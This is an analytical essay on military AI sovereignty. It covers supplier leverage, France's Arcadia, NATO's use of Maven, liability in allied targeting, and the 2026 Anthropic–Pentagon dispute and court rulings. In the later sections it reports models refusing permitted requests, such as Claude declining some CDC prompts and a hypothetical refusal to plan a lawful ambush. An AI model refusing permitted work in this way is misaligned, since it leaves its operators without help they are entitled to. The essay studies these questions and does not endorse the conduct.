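| Version | When a model changes, and whether the old one can come back | An overnight update reorders the target list |
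| Constraint | What the system refuses, and when a case goes to someone senior | A company's filter declines to analyse a hospital that the enemy is firing from |
| Audit | Logs, sources and explanations | The supplier keeps the log, which omits suppressed results |
| Action | Final approval, above all where force may kill | A recommendation passes to a weapon without anyone's approval |

The usual demand for a human in the loop covers only the last row. Wei and Shu argue that a person can be in the loop while an outside supplier determines the options. If a system scans forty vehicles and shows a commander seven, she decides freely among the seven, but whoever set the filter has decided about the other thirty-three. This seems to me the best argument for their position, because it shows how someone can keep the right to make a decision but lose control over part of it.

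Wei and Shu name five ways in which a supplier can shape military decisions without commanding anyone. It can write its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service ("policy injection"). It can update the model or its filters, which changes the errors the system makes ("version drift"). It can suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access, and the possibility alone gives it more bargaining power ("withdrawal leverage"). It may be the only party able to see why the system suppressed or refused an output ("audit asymmetry"). Finally, officers and buyers may adapt to what the product does well until military practice follows the supplier's habits ("normative drift through convenience"). None of this requires bad intent. Public debate focuses on withdrawal, but drift through convenience may be harder to deal with because no single event alerts anyone to it.

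Their remedy is a design in six layers, in which the state may buy the models but owns the software and rules around them. Take a drone photograph of a lorry under some trees:

1. An input layer records where the photograph came from, how reliable the source is and what remains uncertain.
2. One or more models, which may be commercial, analyse it and return a structured result, such as "probable rocket launcher".
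3. A state-controlled orchestration layer puts that result into a common format, checks the confidence and decides whether another model or an analyst should look.
4. A constraint layer applies the state's own rules, for example that a lawyer must review any target near a school.
5. An authorisation layer blocks any action until a designated person or body approves it.
6. An audit layer records the model, its version, the rules that applied, what people did and what happened, so that the state can investigate or return to an earlier version.

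Because every model's results arrive in the same format, the state can in principle replace one model with another without rebuilding the rest of the system. It also needs a plan for working with no model at all. Wei and Shu accept that armed forces will keep depending on commercial suppliers, but want to prevent that dependence from becoming what they call "decision capture".

Wei and Shu describe their paper as conceptual, and it reports no test of the design. They base the design on the "Energetic Paradigm", which shares its name with Shu's institute, and withhold the paradigm's internal methods as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it works, which is a weakness in a proposal that emphasizes auditing. Swapping models is also likely to be harder than the diagram suggests. Two models that both report a confidence of 0.8 may have quite different error rates, so a threshold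 that suits one could be dangerous with the other. The definition is more useful than the design because it gives a buyer six specific things to ask about.

### Building at home in France

France has chosen to build its own military AI. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that the chief of the defence staff says mastery of data will be central to sovereignty and that France can rely on neither China nor the United States for it. In 2024, the armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, and launched GenIAI, a platform for translation, summaries and office work that runs on the ministry's secure network and has reached more than 100,000 users. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that the ministry has favoured language models from the French company Mistral over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. AMIAD is also working on Pendragon, a planned combat unit of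 AI-enabled robots.

The programme closest to targeting is Arcadia, a command platform that uses AI to combine battlefield data into one picture. Its developers include Mistral, Safran, Thales and Airbus, and France took it to a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026, according to The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026). It is meant to remove the need for Maven, which the American software company Palantir sells to NATO.

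One drawback for France is delay. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that the deputy head of France's procurement agency told Reuters a version would be ready for the field by mid-2027. Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, puts entry into service no earlier than the end of that year. The dates may refer to different stages, but either would mean that French forces waited about two years longer than NATO's headquarters for a comparable tool. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) reports that the contracts are worth billions, and that Thales built a contender in five months and plans to bid for every layer of the platform.

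If Thales supplied every layer, France would have a single supplier with most of the leverage Wei and Shu describe, including over updates and explanations. The advantage would be legal, because French ministers and courts can compel a French company to do things they could not easily require of an American one.

Building military AI at home also leaves a country far from independent. France operates ASGARD, its supercomputer for defence AI, and the French company Orange manages its software. But an American company, Hewlett-Packard, designed the machine, and another, Nvidia, supplied its chips. Installed chips normally keep working when political relations change, so this dependence gives the US government more influence over whether France can expand or replace the machine than over a current operation. RSIS concludes that France may achieve operational autonomy but is unlikely to achieve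 technological independence.

German officials fear that adopting Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes seen by Politico and described in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Union declined to fund the project. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reports that officials judged it too exclusively French for now, and that the projects that won money each combined about ten companies from several countries.

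Germany is choosing among domestic and other European systems instead. A person familiar with its shortlist told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years. Its procurement minister said Europe has plenty of knowledge but it is "very fragmented". If each country adopts its own platform to end its dependence, the fragmentation will get worse, and the platforms will still have to exchange data in joint operations.

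### Renting with a substitute ready

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the United States resumed intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations. The purchase took six months from the statement of the requirement and was one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

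Maven processes data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and supports targeting and planning. NATO declared it fully operational in technical terms in June 2026. The alliance's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, says he has yet to find anything that combines such diverse data as flexibly. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp has an obvious interest, but Reuters also found government and military officials who said that Europe has no exact equivalent.

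After the Starshield disruptions, Palantir's head for Europe, Louis Mosley, told Gray that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off, and that customers have full operational control. A supplier can also exert influence in other ways. Software that nobody can switch off may still go without repairs and new features if the supplier leaves, and it may depend on American satellite data. Mosley's word is also weaker evidence than a trial in which NATO cut the connection to Palantir and carried on working.

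In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command raised a different objection, saying it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country with security clearance.

Maven also illustrates how a military could have several AI models to choose from and still be unable to replace the product that connects them. NATO's headquarters plans to use Maven to bring in new models from across the alliance, so it can presumably replace those models fairly easily. But Maven itself performs many of the functions that Wei and Shu assign to the orchestration layer, which they say the state should own.

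In *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question*, former British officer James Maclaren says he thinks allies should accept part of this dependence. He would have them secure access to American chips first and then invest in integration, applications and control of data, because building everything from chips upwards would take decades. He expects the United States to keep supplying its allies, since it profits from the sales and needs capable partners. His expectation is plausible over ten years, but those incentives did not prevent the suspension in March 2025, and even a week's interruption can matter a great deal in a war.

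Al Jundi's *Military Artificial Intelligence and Digital Sovereignty Towards Defence Without Dependence*, from the United Arab Emirates, sets a more demanding condition for renting, which is that a sovereign state can sustain its operations even if one supplier becomes unavailable. It therefore calls for contracts that guarantee ownership of data, access to software and long-term updates. Wei and Shu propose a similar "sovereignty test" for buyers, based on whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification.

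To pass that test, a force has to spend money in peacetime on a second system it may never use. It has to license or build that system, keep its data in a format both systems can read, and train people on the one they do not normally use. Finance ministries tend to cut that kind of spending first, which can leave the force with little more than a contract for a substitute.

### Testing what the state buys

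*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article on the website of the British technology trade association techUK, argues for independent testing, or assurance, on the grounds that a country that cannot evaluate a system itself must rely on the vendor's account, even if the data and computers are within its borders. The article recommends deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, testing it in conditions unlike those of its training, and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

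That last check applies to the Australian example, in which a partner's model recommended a target with a confidence of 0.94. Testers could run the model on past cases whose answers they know and pick out those it scored at about 0.94. If the model was right in roughly 94 of every hundred, the score is accurate. If it was right in only 80, a commander who thought she was accepting a one-in-seventeen chance of error was accepting one in five.

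To assure a system, testers need secure laboratories, realistic data and a supplier willing to give access, and they must repeat the work when the model changes. Several British public bodies can do some of this, but techUK's contributor describes them as fragmented and short of resources for a ministry with more than 400 AI initiatives. Testing also cannot keep a system running after its supplier leaves.

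Even so, testing is probably the best place for most countries to start. A state can test one important function without building a national platform, and the results would help it choose a substitute. A home-built system needs the same tests, since domestic engineers can misjudge a model's accuracy as easily as foreign ones.

### An Australian commander and a partner's tool

Can a state answer for decisions made with AI that it did not build and cannot inspect? In The Cove's scenario, the Australian commander approves the strike within ninety seconds and it goes well. If the man on the screen had instead been a shopkeeper whose deliveries resembled a courier's route, an Australian inquiry might call the commander to explain the decision.

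She can account for her decision to trust the tool. She saw a recommendation, a score and a summary of sixteen hours of the partner's work, and she can report what her legal officer advised and what she asked the partner's staff. But she cannot say why the model picked the shopkeeper over someone else, whether its makers had updated it that month, or what its training data contained.

The law does not necessarily require more of her. Under Additional Protocol I, people who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When Australia joined the treaty, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information available to them at the time. The inquiry would therefore ask what else she could feasibly have checked. It would count against her if an Australian drone was overhead and nobody looked at its pictures. The ninety-second limit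 would also be a weak defence if she could have waited ten minutes without any disadvantage.

The Cove suggests ways to make such checks routine. The operator would read out the model's identity, its confidence and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving. Staff would flag any recommendation that relied on a partner's data or a recently updated model. A second officer would have to agree if the risk to civilians exceeded a set level. These checks would improve the record and might catch an error, but none would show why the model selected the shopkeeper.

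Commanders have always acted on sources they could not inspect. When an officer relies on an informant, an intelligence service can tell her how often he has been right, on which subjects, and whether he has a reason to lie. Australia could keep the same kind of record for a partner's model, drawn from Australian tests and past operations. The state could then explain why it was reasonable to rely on the tool in a particular place and for a particular kind of target. If no such record exists, the commander can explain very little, and the harder questions fall to the Accountable Officer, who is responsible under Australian policy for accepting the tool for Australian use.

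To answer for the strike, Australia needs evidence about how the model behaves, and enough control over versions to know that the evidence still applies. It does not need to own the model, and may not need to see its code. The Australian Institute of International Affairs calls its preferred policy "managed interdependence", in which Australia works closely with allies but keeps the technical capacity to govern, audit and adapt what it fields. For a tool that belongs to a partner, the right to audit may have to come through the alliance agreement, because Australia may have no contract with the company that built it.

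### Liability for assisting another state

If the strike on the shopkeeper breached the law of war, Australia would bear state responsibility for it no matter who made the software. Australia could not pass that responsibility to the partner by showing that the partner's model had proposed him as a target.

The partner could also be responsible. The UN's International Law Commission adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, and if the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state done it. The International Court of Justice treated this as a rule of customary law in 2007. According to the Commission's commentary, the assisting state must also have meant to facilitate the wrongful act, though lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply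 that requirement.

In the Australian case, the partner's knowledge would matter most. If its analysts had learned that the man was a shopkeeper and let the recommendation stand, the partner would have serious difficulty avoiding responsibility under Article 16. If they knew only that their model is sometimes wrong, as every model is, Article 16 would probably not apply.

In the reverse case, Australian drones supply images to the tool and a partner's officer orders the strikes. The tool mistakes farm lorries for rocket launchers three times in a month, and Australian staff see the reports. If Australia keeps sending images for the same use, it will find it much harder to deny knowing what it is assisting. Australia could reduce the risk by providing images only for strikes that meet agreed checks, or by withholding them until the partner corrects the fault.

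Under a rule that depends on knowledge, a state that never tests a partner's tool may know less and so risk less. Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions may partly correct this problem, because it requires states to "ensure respect" for the conventions as well as respect them. The ICRC reads this as requiring states to use their influence over partners and not to assist violations they expect. On that reading, a state would find it hard to defend ignoring a tool's record, but the United States does not accept that the duty extends so far.

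NATO has bought Maven, and although Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, their officers serve in the alliance's command structure. General Markus Laubenthal, a German, was chief of staff at NATO's operational headquarters when it bought Maven, and praised the system for speeding up decisions. A German officer there may prepare a target with software that Germany has declined to buy. Germany can still discipline that officer under German law, but whether a wrongful act is attributed to Germany, NATO or both would depend on who controlled the conduct, not on which country made the software.

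### What ownership leaves undone

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza shows that accountability problems can arise without foreign control of the technology. Lavender is the Israeli military's own system. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2024 that it helped generate lists of people to attack. The military rejected that description and called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Cove's article, Israel's procedures were inadequate for the pace of the strikes if the journalists' account is correct, and adequate but not documented well enough to withstand independent review if the military's is.

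A government with complete technical control can make scrutiny harder, because it can classify the training data, test results and logs, and no outside supplier can contradict it. A foreign purchase, by contrast, tends to leave a contract and sometimes prompts a parliamentary debate about dependence.

Control helps accountability in some respects. Investigators need to know which version of a model was running and what it displayed, so the audit and version elements of Wei and Shu's definition are important to them. Routing and the ability to substitute another model matter more for keeping an operation going. A state with limited money could reasonably insist on complete logs and fixed versions from a foreign supplier before spending money on its own model.

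### Exercises without the supplier or the ally

Most of this disagreement can be tested by experiment. Wei and Shu call for measures of how well a force copes with substitution, whether its rules stay stable when vendors change, and whether its records remain complete. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway is a suitable place to try these measures. It began training staff in August 2025 to bring Maven into the exercises it directs, according to its *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

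An exercise could give the same battle to three headquarters: one with a home-built system, one with a rented system and a substitute, and one with a rented system alone. On the third day, without warning, the directing staff would cut off the suppliers of all three, including the domestic one. Observers would measure how long each headquarters took to resume work, how many targets it missed and how many civilian objects it wrongly nominated as targets. In a second run, the directing staff would remove an ally, taking away its satellite images, communications and liaison officers as well as its software.

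Afterwards, lawyers who had not taken part would pick twenty approved targets and ask the commanders to account for each. If commanders using rented systems could reconstruct their decisions as well as those using the home-built one, this would be good evidence that answerable authority does not depend on ownership. If they could not say which model version they had used or what it had filtered out, Wei and Shu's worry would look justified.

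A headquarters might well be able to account for its decisions in an inquiry but perform poorly when foreign support is withdrawn. In March 2025, Ukrainian officers could in principle have accounted for every order they gave, but they lacked intelligence they needed to give better ones. A slow decline in service would be harder to simulate than a sudden cut, and participants who expected the cut would prepare for it. Removing American support in an exercise would also be politically awkward for NATO, whose top commander is an American general, so national forces may have to run the first such exercises themselves.

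## Whether a supplier may restrict what a military does with its AI

A supplier can cut a military off from its AI or sell it AI on conditions. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fought over two such conditions, first in public and then in two courts. The dispute concerned whether a company may limit a military's lawful use of what it sells. Foreign technology was not an issue, because the buyer and the seller were in the same country.

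One view is that a supplier may not restrict how a military uses its AI, because elected governments and their commanders decide how to fight, and a supplier that rules out a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them. The other view is that a supplier may decline uses for which it judges its product unreliable or the law outdated, as long as the state is free to buy elsewhere.

### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

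US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

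In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, over the winter.

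On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Part of the heading was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Exempting Anthropic from the demand would now have required an exception to department policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense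 Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban.

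He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two statutes. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

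### The case for leaving it to commanders

In a post accusing Anthropic of arrogance and betrayal, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His argument is that the people with authority over the military should be the ones accountable for what it does. If American forces lose a battle because a company ruled out a lawful tactic, generals and politicians will have to explain the loss to Congress and the voters, while the company will not.

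The argument is also practical, because commanders plan around what their equipment will do, and it is unclear exactly what a phrase such as "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. Suppose forty aircraft attack a warship, most of them drones but a few perhaps carrying pilots, and the ship's software can assign and fire interceptors faster than the crew can. The captain needs to know before the attack whether the contract allows this. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it is the part of the company's position that best fits Hegseth's complaint. A captain who could plan around a fixed rule cannot plan around an exception that depends on calling someone outside the chain of command.

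Restrictions also accumulate when a military uses models from several suppliers. A headquarters may run an image through one company's model and send the result to another's. If each company has its own list of forbidden uses, someone has to track which rules apply to which step, and the strictest list may end up governing the whole system.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a more moderate case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects when a supplier sells critical AI but keeps control over some of its lawful uses, because this creates uncertainty during operations. Declining to sell doesn't create that uncertainty, because no one is relying on the company's product.

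### The case for letting a developer decline

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted much of this. He said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had told Michael in January that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess the department about operations.

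The best argument for supplier limits is that a supplier is well placed to judge where its product may fail. A company that makes helicopter engines does not interfere with command when it states the altitude above which they may stall. The buyer wants to know, and Britain's rules for military AI require project teams to define the conditions in which a system is suitable. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it had good grounds for an opinion on whether the model could be trusted to choose whom to kill.

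The engine-manual analogy only partly fits what Anthropic did, because a manual warns the pilot and leaves the decision to the air force, while Anthropic's terms forbade the use. A developer can answer that a warning is not enough when ignoring it would probably lead its product to kill the wrong people, and that nobody is entitled to its help. That answer is persuasive when a company is deciding whether to sign a contract, but weaker once a military depends on the product.

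The restriction on surveillance rests mainly on a different claim, Amodei's argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, and AI could combine them into a profile of each person. He may well be right, but a software company has no special standing to say when the law is out of date, and Congress could decide that itself. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about its own product and within its expertise.

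Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This reason would apply even if Claude never made a mistake and Congress had just updated the law. Many people would let a company turn down work because of its values, but they might hesitate to let it keep the work and set limits for the same reason.

The second view also depends on the state being able to buy elsewhere, as it could in February 2026. Hegseth had mentioned his many other vendors, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. But few companies can train the most capable models. If all of them refused the same use, the state would have to do without it or build its own model, and the refusals would work much like a veto. Agreement among competing developers that a use is unsafe would be strong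 evidence about its safety but much weaker evidence about what the law should allow, because people who run AI companies may share political views for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

States already accept limits on how they use what they buy. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. The refusal annoyed German ministers, but Germany's armed forces kept their sovereignty. A military can therefore accept a supplier's conditions, but this example doesn't settle whether a company should set them, because the Swiss condition came from a government that could be voted out for it.

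### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It brought its case about the older statute and the orders by Trump and Hegseth before Judge Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which set out its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

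| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252, which Congress enacted out of concern that the globalised IT industry left military systems open to attack | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
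| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No | The department had "ample support" for finding that it did |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough |

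Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read the older statute as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On her reading, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn in a negotiation.

She also thought the government's reasons were a pretext. The whole case for the designation came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was the official negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The statute also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

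Judge Lin gave weight to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This point seems weaker than her others, since a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and distrust matters most when it does. Michael's email is harder to explain. Two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he told its chief executive that they had nearly agreed on a contract.

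The appeals judges were more willing to defer. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's challenge. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also reasoned that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

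Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision when the court heard the case in May, while her two colleagues focused on how unpredictable the technology is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts seem to have had different pictures of the overseas operation. According to the San Francisco record, an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a remark to another software company, "questioned" the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that this use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The remark could reasonably worry a commander who heard it second-hand, but once Amodei had cleared it up, it was weak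 evidence that Claude might fail.

The rulings are formally compatible, because "any person" covers more people than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". They are harder to reconcile on free speech. The best evidence for the appeals court's view is the ultimatum, in which Hegseth threatened the designation before Amodei publicly refused and offered signing as the way to avoid it. In Judge Lin's favor, the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department recording a supply chain risk, and nobody raised one until the dispute was in the newspapers. Government lawyers also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger.

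On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The dispute over the statute is mostly about the word "manipulate". In its ordinary sense, the word could cover a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks. But it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often use the other items in a list to interpret the last one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the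 case, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a risk.

The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Judge Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic.

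### What Anthropic could control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A veto would let Anthropic stop a military decision from taking effect. Readers can check whether Anthropic could do this by applying the distinction between authority, accountability, technical control and capability to act to the court record.

Anthropic neither had nor claimed authority over operations, apart from the exceptions it might have granted by telephone. Its two restrictions were contract terms. If the department had broken them, the company could have complained, sued or declined to renew, but it probably would not have found out, because it could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

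After delivery, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and a deployed model does not change by itself. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would have tested before deciding whether to use it. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government offered Judge Lin no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and later said that real-time access was not its true concern.

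The appeals court still found a risk, because a supplier also controls the model before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and the effects of that training remain wherever the model runs. This concern applies even though a deployed model is static, because its tendency to refuse some requests is static too.

A model can refuse requests that its supplier's contract allows and carry out requests that the contract forbids. An officer might ask Claude which of three roads is best for ambushing a convoy. The contract allows the question, but a model trained to weigh harm might decline to answer. Another officer might connect the same model to an armed drone and tell it to attack whatever it classifies as a tank. The contract forbids this, but the model might do it. The clearest refusals in Judge Lin's record are unrelated to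 either of the disputed restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem.

So the majority was concerned about a real form of supplier control, but "any lawful use" is a poor remedy for it. Whether a company signs the clause doesn't determine whether its model will refuse requests. A company could sign and still deliver a model that refuses to plan an ambush. A buyer worried about refusals in combat needs to test for them and set a maximum refusal rate in the contract. The department already tests each new Claude model on prompts that resemble its real work. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, so a model might still refuse for the first time during a battle. But this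 is true of every company's models, and the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

"This is a fundamental black box," Judge Rao said in May, and Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable". Anthropic had argued from almost the same premise. If nobody can fully predict what Claude will do, relying on it during an operation is risky, and letting it select and attack people on its own is at least as risky. The majority treated this unpredictability as a reason to distrust the supplier, but a commander might equally treat it as a reason to adopt the first restriction.

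Wei and Shu's category of "policy injection", in which a supplier writes its own rules into the model or the terms of service, covers both kinds of restriction. The Anthropic case is a good reason to split the category. Unlike a trained refusal, which takes effect regardless of any promise, a contract term that the supplier can neither monitor nor enforce leaves the state in control of what happens in an operation and works only if officials keep their promises.

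### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had the kind of power that Michael's memorandum attributed to Anthropic. In August 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the report and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

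Azure runs on Microsoft's own computers, so the company could end a subscription itself, but it had less power to inspect how the service was used. Smith said that the review had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's data, and the company began the review only after journalists had published their reports. A cloud supplier may therefore be able to stop a use but not detect it, and so depend on leaks and news reports to enforce its own terms.

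Israeli officers kept their legal authority to gather intelligence but lost one means of doing so, perhaps only briefly. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article. If so, the condition that the state can go elsewhere was met even in wartime, and the restriction mainly caused the unit delay and expense. The restriction did not make anyone in Israel answer for the surveillance or establish whether it was legal.

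Both sides can cite the case. Microsoft, a private company in another country, decided to cut off a service that a military unit was using, without an order from any court or government. People who think commanders should decide can see this as a clear example of the danger, and a worse one than anything Anthropic could have done. People on the other side can reply that Microsoft learned a customer was probably breaking its published terms, investigated, and withdrew only the services concerned. If Microsoft's terms had been as unenforceable as Anthropic's, it could have done little more than protest.

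The terms a military seeks in its contract should depend on how the AI is deployed. If the supplier hosts the AI, it could withdraw it suddenly, so the buyer should ask for notice and a substitute. If the supplier hands over a finished model, withdrawal mainly affects future versions, and the buyer should concentrate on testing what it has received. The Pentagon had arranged to receive Claude as a finished model, but at first it defended its decision by citing fears that apply to hosted AI.

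### What the courts left open

Neither court ruled on whether suppliers should be able to set limits or whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another vendor, and nothing in the appeals court's reasoning obliges a company to sell. The courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Judge Lin held that the government could end the relationship through ordinary procedures but could not punish the company. The appeals courtری read the 2018 Act as also allowing the department to exclude the company from its contractors' work.

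The difference matters for the policy question because a company has little freedom to decline if declining would ruin it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies would take such losses to keep a contract term. Thayer and Amodei both accept that a company may turn down military business, so they should be able to agree that a company that does so should lose that business and little else. They would still disagree about a company that wants to sell to the military and set conditions.

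A rehearing would settle what "manipulate" means, and therefore whether a company risks exclusion for openly building limits into a model. Even a complete win for Anthropic would leave the department free to buy only from companies that accept "any lawful use."

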